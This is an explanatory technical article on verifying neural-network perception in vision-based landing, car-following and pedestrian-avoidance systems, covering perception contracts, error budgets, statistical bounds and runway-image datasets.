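# Verifying neural-network perception in automatic landing, adaptive cruise control and pedestrian avoidance

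## What the networks estimate and what depends on it

Some aircraft and cars use a camera for part of their guidance. A deep neural network, a program trained on many labelled examples, estimates a few quantities from each image, such as the aircraft's position relative to the runway, the distance to the car ahead or the position of a pedestrian. Ordinary control software then uses these estimates to steer, brake or descend. Some of the estimates are wrong, and no known training method removes all the errors. To show that such a vehicle is safe, engineers therefore have to work out how large an error the rest of the system can tolerate and whether the network's errors stay within that limit.

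### The loop and its notation

*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) divides an autonomous vehicle that uses vision into four parts. A sensor, here a camera, captures an image. A perception network (the neural network plus any geometric calculation after it) turns the image into a state estimate. A controller turns the estimate into a command, and the dynamics, or physics of the vehicle, turn the command into motion. The motion changes the next image and the cycle repeats, which engineers call a closed loop.

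Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the whole cycle in one line:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(x(t), e)))

The formula reads from the inside out. x(t) is the true state at time step t, which includes position, heading, speed and perhaps the gap to the vehicle in front. e is the environment, such as light, rain or fog. The function h represents the camera and perception network together, and returns their estimate for that state and environment. g is the controller, which receives only the estimate. f is the physics, which takes the true state and the controller's command and gives the true state one step later.

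A system is safe, for a stated range of starting states and environments, if no run from any of those states in any of those environments reaches an unsafe state. The engineer specifies which states are unsafe. For a car keeping its lane, Miao and colleagues use every state in which the car is at least half a lane's width from the lane's centre.

Because the loop is closed, an error at one moment changes what the camera sees at the next. If one bad estimate makes a car drift left, a good estimate from its new position can bring it back. But the first error can also take the vehicle to a place where the network performs worse. The average error over a fixed set of photographs does not measure either effect.

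The formula assumes that the environment stays constant during a run, although sun glare comes and goes. It also assumes that h has no memory, although many real systems smooth their estimates over several images. Mitra and colleagues list perception with memory among the problems that most current verification methods leave open.

### Landing, following and stopping

Some airliners can already land without any input from the pilot, but only at runways with the highest grade of instrument landing system, a set of radio antennas that marks the correct path. Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, an early account from an Airbus research centre, puts the number of airports that Airbus aircraft use at nearly 4,000. Fewer than 1,000 of them have any such system, and fewer than 100 have the grade that automatic landing needs. A camera could stand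 in for the missing antennas. An A350 landed itself by computer vision in 2020, according to Acubed's *Airbus Validates Computer Vision-Based Technologies to Increase Safety Through Automation*. Airbus (2026) describes its current Vision Landing Application as an additional, independent source of position, still in research and "far from commercial certification". (Regulators have certified emergency autoland products for small aircraft, but those navigate mainly by satellite.)

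In automatic landing, the network has to estimate the aircraft's pose, which is its position and orientation relative to the runway. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a prototype in which a network finds keypoints, recognisable points on the runway whose real positions are on record. A standard geometric routine called perspective-n-point then computes the camera pose that best fits where those points appear in the image. The controller uses the pose to follow a 3° descent that starts 2.3 km from touchdown and 120 m above the ground. The approach fails if the aircraft leaves a corridor that narrows towards the runway. The fallback is a go-around, in which the aircraft breaks off the approach, climbs and tries again. A go-around is expensive but safe, as long as something other than the faulty estimate shows that the aircraft has left the corridor.

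Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen speed and slows it when the car in front gets too close. Many versions use radar, but *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, by Stein, Mano and Shashua, describes one that computes the gap and its rate of change from one camera, and derives limits on the accuracy of both. In the system that Miao and colleagues study, one network detects the vehicle ahead and another finds the lane, and the controller uses their estimates to set throttle, brake and steering. The most serious failures are overestimating the gap and missing the vehicle ahead entirely, because either can make the car close in on it. In Miao and colleagues' simulations, rain and fog cause both errors. Underestimating the gap makes the car brake for no reason, which is a hazard to vehicles behind. The driver is the fallback. Mobileye, which supplies camera-based driver assistance,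 states that even its hands-off system always requires "the driver's full attention and eyes on the road".

Pedestrian avoidance needs estimates of the pedestrian's distance and of what Mitra and colleagues call intent, meaning whether the person is about to step into the road. The controller uses these to decide whether to brake and how hard. Failure means hitting the pedestrian. There is little to fall back on, because braking is both the normal action and the last resort, and a driver who has been relying on the system may have a second or less to notice that it has not braked.

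### Why nobody can write the specification in pixels

Verifying conventional software means, roughly, checking that the code does what its specification says. Engineers state the required behaviour, and reviewers trace the code back to the requirements. Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, point out that this tracing fails for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from data. In practice, the only evidence left is often a score on images held back from training. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, treats testing as only one part of verification because testing cannot show the absence of errors.

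A runway detector is hard to verify because nobody can write a specification for it. The specification would have to state which of all possible arrays of pixel values show a runway, including in low sun or haze and with worn paint or wet asphalt. If one existed, it could be used to detect runways without the network.

An engineer can, however, state how far the estimate may be from the truth. In Mitra and colleagues' example of a lane detector, it is easy to require that the estimated distance s_est from the lane's centre differ from the true distance s by at most r, whereas describing lane markings by pixel colour is hopeless. The limit can vary, and a perception contract generalises the idea by giving each true state its own set of permitted estimates.

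This solves the problem of wording, but the requirement now refers to the true value s, which is not an input to the network. Analysing the network's weights cannot settle whether the requirement holds, because the weights relate images to estimates and contain no record of where the car really was. The true value has to come from an independent source. A simulator supplies it for free and an instrumented test vehicle supplies it at some expense, but in normal operation nobody has it.

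### Verifying the network and verifying the loop

Much research verifies networks on their own, as functions from input to output. The usual property is local robustness, which means that the output moves by no more than δ when each pixel of an image a changes by up to ε. In symbols, |N(a′) − N(a)| ≤ δ for every image a′ within ε of a, where N is the network. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), a paper about keypoint detectors, contrasts this work with research on the safety of the whole closed loop.

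Robustness is useful because it rules out, for the images examined, that a little sensor noise greatly shifts the estimated position of a runway corner. But the guarantee covers only small changes to those images, and a foggy version of the same scene is usually far outside ε. The estimate N(a) may also be wrong to begin with, in which case the proof shows that slightly changed images give similarly wrong estimates. Finally, δ is measured in pixels or metres at the network's output and doesn't indicate what the vehicle will do.

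System-level verification checks whether the vehicle as a whole behaves safely. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates how far an aircraft on a taxiway is from the centre line and how far its heading is off. The safety property is that the aircraft never strays more than 8 m from the line. The network's mean error in that distance was 1.185 m, about a seventh of the permitted deviation, but this average does little to show that the aircraft will stay within the limit. When the researchers sorted headings into three classes, the network named the right class for only 4,748 of the 7,035 images in the most common class. Whether such mistakes take an aircraft off the taxiway depends on how the controller responds to them and on whether they occur singly or in long runs.

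The loop is also much harder to analyse than the network. Li and colleagues judge the perception code in their landing system to be well beyond the capabilities of network verification tools, even when the aircraft is left out of the analysis. Most researchers therefore replace the camera and network with a simpler model, called an abstraction. An abstraction is conservative if it never makes the system look safer than it is, and much of the argument over any given safety result is about whether its abstraction is conservative.

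### Proof, statistical bound, testing and falsification

A *proof* covers every case in a stated set. The common method for a closed loop is to compute a reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in at a given time, and show that it contains no unsafe states. The result is certain if its premises are true. One premise in the landing study is that the network's estimates stay within a permitted range, which Li and colleagues could measure but not prove.

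A *statistical bound* is a limit on a probability, computed from random samples and given with a stated confidence. Suppose a fraction p̂ of n independent samples meet a condition that the engineer fixed in advance. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a lower bound on the true probability p: with confidence 1 − δ, p is at least p̂ − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. Li and colleagues wanted a gap of one percentage point between p̂ and the bound at 99.9% confidence, which takes about 34,500 samples. The samples have to come from the conditions the vehicle will meet, because photographs taken on clear days bound the error only on clear days. Păsăreanu and colleagues state this requirement as an assumption of their analysis.

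*Testing* means running some cases and checking the results. Li and colleagues ran 30 random simulated landings in conditions that their analysis had passed, and all 30 stayed in the corridor. But a system that failed in 9.5% of landings would still produce 30 successes in a row about one time in twenty. Valentin and colleagues cite the aviation industry's target of no more than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. By the same arithmetic, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure.

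*Falsification* is a directed search, usually in simulation, for a case that breaks the safety requirement. One genuine counterexample refutes the claim that the system is safe, but a search that finds none does not prove the claim, however long it runs. In the landing study, a refinement procedure identified a group of starting positions and light conditions, and the aircraft left the corridor in all 30 simulations that the researchers then ran from that group.

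Current tools combine these methods. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a procedure that divides the starting states into cells. Within each cell, it simulates densely sampled cases to look for a violation and computes sound bounds on where the system can go next. Those bounds apply to a surrogate for the camera and the network, so whether they hold for the real system still depends on how accurately the surrogate represents both.

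### What one pixel costs

How much an error in the image matters depends on geometry, and the simplest camera model is enough to compare the three applications. Let an object of real width W stand at distance d, and let it appear w pixels wide in a camera whose focal length is f, also in pixels. Light passing through a pinhole forms two similar triangles, so W/d = w/f, and

d = fW/w

A small error δw in the measured width then shifts the estimated distance by about d²·δw/(fW). The survey *Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2021) gives the same expression. Because d is squared, a one-pixel error shifts the estimate four times as much at twice the distance. The figures below use f = 1000 pixels, and height in place of width for the pedestrian.

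| Object | Real size | Distance | Size in image | Error from one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | 45 m wide | 2,300 m | 19.6 pixels | 118 m |
| Car ahead | 1.8 m wide | 60 m | 30 pixels | 2 m |
| Pedestrian | 1.7 m tall | 40 m | 42.5 pixels | 0.9 m |

These figures are not predictions for any product, because real systems measure more than one dimension of the object, combine several images and often add other sensors. The runway figure still agrees in order of magnitude with Valentin and colleagues, who write that a runway may be less than ten pixels wide in the image and that errors above two pixels can shift the pose by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight.

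The runway error is probably the easiest to tolerate, although it looks the worst. On a 3° descent, an along-track error of 118 m changes the correct height by only about 6 m, and by 500 m from touchdown the one-pixel error has shrunk to under 6 m along the track. The aircraft also has time to correct. Errors in direction are harder to tolerate. One pixel spans about 0.06°, and Acubed considered even a 0.1° error large because the full usable range of the vertical guidance is only ±0.7°.

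An error of 2 m in a 60 m gap is tolerable for the car, but the controller also needs the speed at which the gap is closing. The obvious way to calculate this is to divide the difference between two distance estimates by the time between them. If the estimates are 0.1 seconds apart and err by 2 m in opposite directions, the computed speed is wrong by 40 m/s. If they are a full second apart, the error falls to 4 m/s, but by then the first estimate is a second old. *Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* describes as surprising its finding that most of the published methods it reviewed still use consecutive images.

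For pedestrians, W itself is uncertain. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) derives from the pinhole formula that the relative errors in focal length, real size and image size add up. A runway's width is on record and a car's width varies modestly by model, but people vary more. *MonoLoco* (Bertoni, Kreiss and Alahi, 2019) derives the error from assuming one height for everybody as the true distance times |1 − assumed height/true height|. Adult heights have a standard deviation of about 7 cm within each sex. If the system assumes 1.70 m, a person of 1.63 m who is 40 m away appears to be 41.7 m away. This error is larger than the one-pixel figure, and it is dangerous because the person is closer than the system estimates.

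A car travelling at 72 km/h that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² stops in 38.6 m, so a controller that brakes when the estimated distance is 40 m has a margin of 1.4 m. For the person of 1.63 m, it would start braking at a true distance of 38.4 m, slightly too late to stop. For a child of 1.20 m, it would start at 28 m and hit the child at about 43 km/h. This is the crudest case, since a network can learn to tell children from adults, but a higher-resolution camera would not remove the error because the image size was already measured correctly.

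## Deriving the permitted error from the safety requirement

Engineers work out how accurate a perception network has to be by working backwards from the accident they want to prevent, through the physics and the controller, to the network's estimate. For a landing, they would start from the edges of the approach corridor. Car following is an easier first example because the whole calculation fits in a few lines.

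### The error budget of a following car

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The follower reacts after 0.5 s and then brakes at 6 m/s². A car that brakes from speed v at a constant rate a travels v²/(2a) before it stops. The follower therefore covers 30 × 0.5 = 15 m before it brakes and 30²/12 = 75 m while it brakes, and the leader covers 30²/16 = 56.25 m. Once the leader brakes, the follower is the faster of the two until it stops, so the gap shrinks all the way and is smallest at the end. The least safe gap at the start is

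15 + 75 − 56.25 = 33.75 m

If the controller holds the estimated gap at 45 m and the network overestimates by 5 m, the true gap is 40 m, which is still enough. The largest overestimate the car can tolerate is 45 − 33.75 = 11.25 m.

This budget limits only overestimates of the gap. If the network underestimates the gap by 20 m, the car follows at 65 m and cannot hit the leader. Even a network that always reported a gap of zero would meet the safety requirement, because the car would brake to a halt and stay there. Miao and colleagues exclude such trivial solutions with a softer, separate requirement that any correction should interfere little with normal driving. An engineer who wants to limit needless braking has to state that as a requirement too, which will limit underestimates.

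The budget is also fragile. Each row below changes one number in the example and keeps the estimated gap at 45 m.

| Change | Least safe gap | Permitted overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.75 m | 11.25 m |
| Both cars at 20 m/s | 18.3 m | 26.7 m |
| Both cars at 35 m/s | 43.0 m | 2.0 m |
| Reaction after 0.8 s | 42.75 m | 2.25 m |
| Follower brakes at 5 m/s² | 48.75 m | none |
| Follower at 32 m/s, leader at 30 m/s | 45.1 m | none |

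At 30 m/s, every extra 0.1 s of delay uses up 3 m of the budget. If the camera delivers ten images a second and the network misses the leader's braking in three of them, the delay rises from 0.5 s to 0.8 s and uses up most of the budget, even if every distance estimate before the braking was correct. Speed estimates also need to be accurate, because a closing speed of only 2 m/s that the controller fails to detect uses up the whole budget, as the last row shows.

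Many cruise controllers lengthen the gap as the car speeds up. One that holds a gap of 1.5 seconds of travel also follows at 45 m at 30 m/s, but its error budget changes much less with speed, from 11.7 m at 20 m/s to 6.7 m at 40 m/s. As a share of the gap, the budget still falls, from 39% at 20 m/s to 25% at 30 m/s and 11% at 40 m/s.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of driving rules, uses the same calculation. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) explains that RSS makes the following car responsible for the gap. *Vision Zero* (2019) notes that RSS also assumes this car accelerates during its reaction time. With an acceleration of 2 m/s², the smallest safe gap in the example grows to 39.1 m and the budget shrinks by almost half, to 5.9 m.

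*VLM-CASE* (2026) instead adjusts the gap to suit the perception. It adds a margin of (d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α to the RSS distance, where d₀, τ and α are constants and o scores forward visibility from 0 to 1, so the margin is zero in perfect visibility. The uncertain quantity can also be something other than the gap. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) uses radar to measure the distance and applies the RSS formula to a learned estimate of road friction.

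### The perception contract and its proof rule

A budget of 11.25 m covers one quantity at one speed. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) proposed an early form of the perception contract, which covers a whole range of states. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) developed a theory of such contracts, and Li and colleagues define the contract in a form that suits a whole run of the vehicle.

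Let R be the set of states in which the vehicle must stay, X₀ its possible starting states, and E a range of environments. Let X be a larger set of states that includes X₀. A perception contract is a map M that gives each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates and meets two conditions:

- *Conformance*: for every state x in X and every environment e in E, the real estimate h(x, e) lies in M(x).
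- *Correctness*: if an arbitrary choice from M(x) replaces the network's estimate at every step, no run from X₀ leaves R.

For the two cars at 30 m/s, M(d) contains every estimate up to d + 11.25 m, where d is the true gap. The arithmetic above establishes correctness, but conformance depends on the particular network, weather and roads.

The proof rule is that if M meets both conditions and X contains every state the real system can reach, the real system never leaves R. At the start, the network's estimate is one that M permits, so the system with M could also reach the vehicle's next state. The same holds at every later step. Every real run is therefore also a run of the system with M, and by correctness none of those runs leaves R.

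Li and colleagues note that X can be a very crude over-approximation of the reachable states. This avoids the circularity of having to analyse the network, which nobody can do, in order to choose X. For the two cars, one could take every gap from 0 to 300 m and every speed from 0 to 50 m/s, and then prove the much stronger result that the gap never reaches zero. Instead of justifying X in advance, the engineer can compute the states that the system can reach under M and check that they all lie inside X. The step-by-step argument then shows that the real vehicle stays among those states. With a crude X, however, the network must conform even at states the vehicle never visits, where it may perform badly.

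Astorga and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from an invariant, a set of states that the vehicle never leaves once it is inside. Miao and colleagues write the correctness condition for this version as

f(x, g(M(x))) ⊆ R for every x in R

where R is now the invariant. In words, if the vehicle is in R and the controller acts on any permitted estimate, the vehicle is still in R one step later. The network has to conform only inside R. The main theorem of Astorga and colleagues has one further premise, that the mathematical model of vehicle and road must reproduce everything the real ones can do. A model can achieve this by being vague. It may, for instance, allow skids up to a certain size without representing how wet the road is.

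The choice of invariant greatly affects which perception errors are acceptable. For a lane-keeping car, Astorga and colleagues first required that each step bring the car closer to the centre of the lane and to the right heading. The controller achieves this with perfect perception, but with a real network it fails near the centre. There, a tiny error can make the car appear to be on the wrong side of the centre line, so the controller steers away from the line, which is harmless but breaks the invariant. The researchers divided the car's positions and headings into 40 regions and collected 24,144 simulated images. Under the strict invariant, the network's estimates were acceptable for every image in only 22 regions. When the invariant was relaxed to let the car move freely near the centre, the number rose to 30. The other ten included regions where the car was near the edge and pointing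 outwards, and there the network often erred and the controller drove the car off the road.

### How engineers find a contract

Hsieh and colleagues derive the contract from the safety requirement. They fit the centre of M(x) to recorded estimates by regression, then analyse the controller's code to find the largest set around that centre that keeps the car safe. This construction guarantees correctness for estimates inside the set, and they then measure how often the network's estimates fall inside it. In some conditions over 90% did, but in parts of the state space far fewer did, which they attribute to their demanding invariant. For their landing system, Li and colleagues instead make M(x) large enough to hold a chosen share of the sampled estimates, then check whether they can prove safety with it.

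The method of Astorga and colleagues alternates between the two conditions. A learning algorithm proposes a contract, in the form of a decision tree, that includes every acceptable pair of true value and estimate in the data. A solver then searches for a pair that the contract permits but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the algorithm proposes a new contract that excludes that pair. For a car driving at 2.5 to 3.0 m/s, the method produced contracts in all 40 regions. It took an average of about 15 rounds in the 30 good regions and about 30 rounds in the other 10.

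The researchers acknowledge a gap in the proofs. The solver sometimes returns false counterexamples because it approximates trigonometric functions. When it returns only false counterexamples, the researchers accept the contract without having strictly proved it correct.

Testing a network against a contract can expose errors that a test drive would miss. In one simulated scene, a car is in the rightmost of three lanes, close to the middle lane and pointing towards it. The network detects only two lanes and places the car in the left one, so the controller keeps its heading when it should steer right. At low speed the car stays within the invariant and the drive looks safe. The estimate still violates the contract, because the contract must hold at every speed in the model, and at higher speeds the same mistake breaks the invariant.

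### One bound for all states, or many

The simplest contract sets the same error limit everywhere. Mitra and colleagues judge that this works in fairly constant surroundings but becomes too restrictive as conditions vary more. In car-following, for example, a one-pixel error with the camera from the earlier pinhole calculation shifts the estimated distance of a car 45 m ahead by 1.1 m, and that of a car 150 m ahead by 12.5 m. A uniform limit of 11.25 m would therefore reject the network for a one-pixel error at 150 m, where an overestimate is harmless because the following car has more than 100 m in which to get better images. Similarly, Astorga and colleagues point out that in lane keeping, a car in the middle of the lane and parallel to it tolerates more error than one at the edge or at an angle.

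The shape of the permitted set also affects how many of the acceptable training pairs it contains. Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, used simple shapes such as spheres around a centre. Astorga and colleagues compared these with their decision trees and found that the simple shapes contained on average 95% of the acceptable pairs in the good regions but only 51% in the difficult ones. In this comparison, the decision-tree algorithm found no tree for between two and seven of the 40 regions, but the trees it did find contained practically all the acceptable pairs. The trees took more than 90 seconds per region to compute, compared with 5 seconds for the simple shapes.

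When the bounds come from data, splitting the states into regions also means that each region's bound must hold with higher confidence. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides the total permitted risk of a wrong bound equally among the regions. If the total is 5% and there are seven regions, each bound may be wrong with a probability of only about 0.7%, which makes it larger than it would be at 5%.

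In one test the gain outweighed this drawback, but only with enough regions. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) tried the idea on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to climb a hill, with a network that estimates the car's position from images. The paper adds up the widths of the reachable sets over 90 time steps, so a smaller total means a tighter proof. The total was about 9.5 with two regions, 6.0 with three and 4.4 with seven. The best rival method, whose bounds varied with time instead of position, gave 5.5. Using seven regions took 256 hours of computing, compared with 48 for the rival method, because the verifier has to follow several branches when a reachable set straddles a boundary between regions.

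### The weakest assumption

All these contracts start from data about a particular network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) instead uses only the controller and the physics to compute what any network would have to do to keep the system safe. The system is safe if and only if the camera and network together satisfy this condition, which is called the weakest assumption because it forbids only what safety requires it to forbid.

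The method needs a model with a finite number of states, in which the estimates can take any value. The algorithm marks every state in which the safety property has already failed. It then works backwards and marks any state from which the vehicle's own motion leads to a failure before the next estimate arrives, since no estimate could prevent that failure. Next it merges the states that an observer who sees only the true values and estimates could not tell apart, and marks a merged state if any of its members is marked. Finally it deletes the marked states, and the assumption allows exactly the sequences that remain.

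The case study is TaxiNet, the Boeing taxiing network. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line, as before, and must never turn more than 35° away from it. The coarsest version of the model has three positions and three headings. The aircraft is near the line (within 2.7 m), left of it or right of it, and it points roughly straight ahead (within about 11.7°), left or right. The network can report any of the nine combinations, and the controller responds to each by going straight, turning left or turning right. If the network's estimates are always correct, the aircraft in the model never exceeds either limit.

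The number of acceptable estimates depends heavily on where the aircraft is:

- Near the line and pointing straight ahead, all nine are acceptable, because no single command can cause a failure from there.
- To one side but parallel to the line, or near the line but pointing away from it, six are acceptable.
- To one side and pointing further outwards, only three are, namely those that make the controller turn back.

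Păsăreanu and colleagues extract such rules automatically and call them local specifications. They prove that a network obeying all of them satisfies the weakest assumption. Each rule relates the true state to a set of permitted estimates, so the rules are in effect a perception contract obtained without fitting to data.

The paper's appendix lists how often the real network made each kind of mistake on 11,108 images, and these rates can be used to test the strictest rule. The network reported the aircraft's position correctly 60% of the time when the aircraft was to the right of the line, and its heading correctly 52% of the time when the aircraft pointed right. If the two errors are independent, as the paper's probabilistic model assumes, then when the aircraft is right of the line and pointing right, both values are correct in 31% of cases and the estimate is acceptable in 74%, so the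 rule is much more lenient than requiring both values to be correct. In the other 26% of cases, the aircraft in the model leaves the taxiway or turns too far on the next step.

On a finer grid, with 101 positions and three headings, the model of the controller and aircraft had 92,709 states. The algorithm reduced it to an assumption with 301 states in 82 seconds on a laptop.

The researchers also derive a version of the assumption that refers only to the estimates, for use when the true state is unknown. It restricts the sequence of estimates. From the starting position, for example, an estimate that makes the aircraft turn right is acceptable, but the next one must make it turn left. This version is stricter, and for some systems it may allow no sequence at all. It also depends on the accuracy of the aircraft model, which leaves out wind. A network that had frozen and always reported an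 aircraft on the line and pointing straight ahead would satisfy it, because the modelled aircraft starts there and no wind pushes it off course.

### What each approach needs and how it fails

To build a contract, engineers need many images with known true states, a model of the controller and physics, and a stated range of environments. They get a requirement that fits their existing network, and sometimes a list of the conditions in which it holds. A weakest assumption needs no images, so engineers can derive it before they train the network and use it as a specification. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industry partner uses the local specifications to help work out what to require of the network.

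The weakest assumption is the most general contract, since any other correct contract is stricter. Astorga and colleagues don't look for it because it depends on every possible state of vehicle and road at once, and may be too complicated to write down in any logic that a solver can handle. Păsăreanu and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing position and heading into a finite grid, but the number of states grows quickly as a model includes more quantities.

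A contract fails when it is too loose to prove anything. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which extends contracts from safety to stability, notes that one can always achieve conformance by enlarging the permitted sets, but the proof may then fail. Suppose the network in the following car overestimates the gap by up to 15 m in fog. A contract that allows 15 m of error is accurate, but when the controller holds a measured gap of 45 m, the true gap could be 30 m, and the proof fails. This does not show that the car will crash, because the contract allows the worst error at every moment and the network may rarely make it. The engineer can exclude fog from the permitted conditions, improve the network, or have the controller hold 49 m instead of 45 m. The last option is probably the cheapest, and it is easy to miss if one thinks safety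 depends only on the network.

A weakest assumption is of no use when no real network can meet it. At 36 m/s, any overestimate by the car that holds an estimated 45 m breaks the requirement. Păsăreanu and colleagues found a less extreme form of the problem in TaxiNet. They calculated the probability that the network would violate the estimates-only assumption during a run, and for both networks they tried, it approached 1 as the run got longer, though more slowly for the more accurate network. Any constant risk per image has this effect. At ten images a second, a network that makes a forbidden estimate once in a million images makes one about every 28 hours of driving.

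Conformance has the same difficulty, since it must also hold in every state and environment. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore describes perception contracts as assuming a bound on the estimator's accuracy. Păsăreanu (2025) instead gives up the absolute guarantee, returning to the taxiing aircraft in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* to bound the probability of failure as conditions change.

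## Measuring the network's error against the truth

To check whether a network conforms to its contract, engineers collect images, establish the true state for each one and compare it with the network's estimate. They need to sort the errors by state and by condition, because the contract's limits can differ between states and a network may meet them at noon but not at dusk.

### Where the true values come from

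In simulation, the engineer chooses the aircraft's pose and the program renders the matching image, so the true value is known without measurement and is, in principle, exact. For real images, the true value has to come from a second instrument or a human labeller, and both introduce errors.

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) describes a camera system that the Swiss company Daedalean tested with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 18 approaches in Florida, flown in a Cessna. The best reference on board was GPS, which the researchers assumed to be accurate to 10 m. From 2 km away, 10 m of height corresponds to an angle of 0.29°, nearly three times the 0.1° that Acubed considered a large error. The flights could therefore reveal gross errors but not confirm the accuracy that a landing needs.

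Real-time kinematic positioning (RTK), which corrects satellite signals with data from a fixed station, is much more accurate. *ForVis* (2026), a dataset of drone flights, reports horizontal noise of about 2 cm for most flights over open ground. Under trees the receiver could not hold the correction, and the noise rose to between 1.6 and 2.8 m.

The reference must also match the image in time. In *An RTK-SLAM Dataset for Absolute Accuracy Evaluation in GNSS-Degraded Environments* (2026), the camera lagged the motion sensor by about 20 ms. An aircraft flying at 70 m/s covers 1.4 m in that time. Engineers can correct such a delay once they know it. *Camera Calibration Using Inaccurate and Asynchronous Discrete GPS Trajectory from Drones* (2026) estimates the unknown time offset and altitude error in its GPS tracks, along with the camera's orientation.

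On a test car, the usual reference for the gap is lidar, which times laser pulses reflected from the car ahead and is typically accurate to a few centimetres. The gap can also be calculated from the positions of the two cars if both carry RTK receivers. RTK works well on an open test track. On a road lined with trees, errors like those in *ForVis* would be about as large as the 2 m error that one pixel causes at 60 m, so the reference would be no more accurate than the camera.

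Pedestrians carry no receivers, so people usually label them by hand, drawing a box around each person in the image. The box gives a position in pixels, but to get a distance the labeller also needs lidar data or must assume the person's height, which caused the error for the child in the pinhole example. With an assumed height, a box that is one pixel too short adds 0.9 m to the estimated distance of a pedestrian at 40 m. Intent is even harder to label, because the labeller can record only whether the person stepped into the road.

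Labelling is slow. Daedalean's trained annotators took about 20 seconds to mark the runway in each image, or about 1,100 hours for the project's 200,000 real images. Balduzzi and colleagues also found that some of the images with the largest errors were ones the annotators had labelled wrongly and the network had got right.

### LARD 2.0: runways from five simulators

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) presents an open dataset of about 110,000 rendered runway images. It succeeds the smaller, mostly synthetic dataset in *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023). The images show about 980 runways at 260 of the world's busiest airports. They come from three virtual globes (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS), which lay satellite photographs over a terrain model, and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator).

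The dataset is based on an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The aircraft must be between 6,000 m and 280 m from the start of the runway, at most 3° to either side of the centre line, and on a path that slopes between 1.8° and 5.2°. The permitted roll shrinks from 30° in the farthest segment to 10° in the nearest. The runway must have the usual striped marking at its start, and the weather must be clear. An extended domain covers poses that exceed a limit but stay within twice its value.

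For each runway, the researchers drew ten random poses in each of three distance segments and rendered the same poses in all five programs. Of the roughly 30,000 images this would have given per program, between 18,000 and 26,000 remained after they discarded unusable ones, for instance those where the camera was inside a hillside or the runway's markings were missing.

The public database of runway corners is usually wrong by a few metres, which is enough to make a label useless. The same coordinates also fall in slightly different places in each program. To find the corners accurately, Bougacha and colleagues placed a virtual camera above the start of each runway, looking straight down, and trained a detector on 500 hand-labelled images. They then converted the corners' pixel positions back into coordinates for each program. The ground truth therefore depends partly on another neural network,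 although that network has a much easier task.

The benchmark tests only the first stage of a landing system, in which a network draws a box around each runway. Its score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the network misses runways or reports false ones. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, exceeds a threshold. The score is an average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The researchers trained one network only on runways inside the domain and a second on the extended domain as well.

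| Trained on | Score inside the domain | Score including the extended domain | Extended-domain runways found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain only | 0.697 | 0.650 | 4,632 of 8,178 |
| Domain and extended domain | 0.627 | 0.694 | 7,808 of 8,178 |

The second network appears worse inside the domain mainly because the scoring counts every extended-domain runway it finds as a false alarm. Bougacha and colleagues propose a modified score that accepts these detections without requiring them. Under the modified score, the two networks are almost equal, at 0.688 and 0.698.

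None of these figures measures error in metres. The first network scores 0.967 at a threshold of 0.5, but a box shifted sideways by a third of its width, or 15 m on a runway 45 m wide, still passes that threshold. The benchmark leaves out the later stages that would find the corners inside the box and compute the pose, so it cannot show whether a network conforms to a contract on pose.

### From simulated images to real ones

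Bougacha and colleagues also trained eleven networks on different mixtures of the five sources. The one trained on all five did best on average. The one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four sources. If changing the simulator can reduce performance this much, a good score on one simulator is weak evidence of how a network will perform with a real camera. The researchers agree with earlier work that simulated data alone cannot validate such a system, but they respond by using more simulators, and their benchmark includes no real images.

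*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) attributes the gap between simulated and real images to differences in object appearance, environment, sensor, background and scene composition. Simulated images can still be useful for training. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on 1,000 real images, on 10,000 simulated images from X-Plane, or on both, and tested them on 200 real daytime images from airports absent from the training data. The average precision, out of 100, was 58.6 with real images, 59.0 with simulated ones and 65.3 with both.

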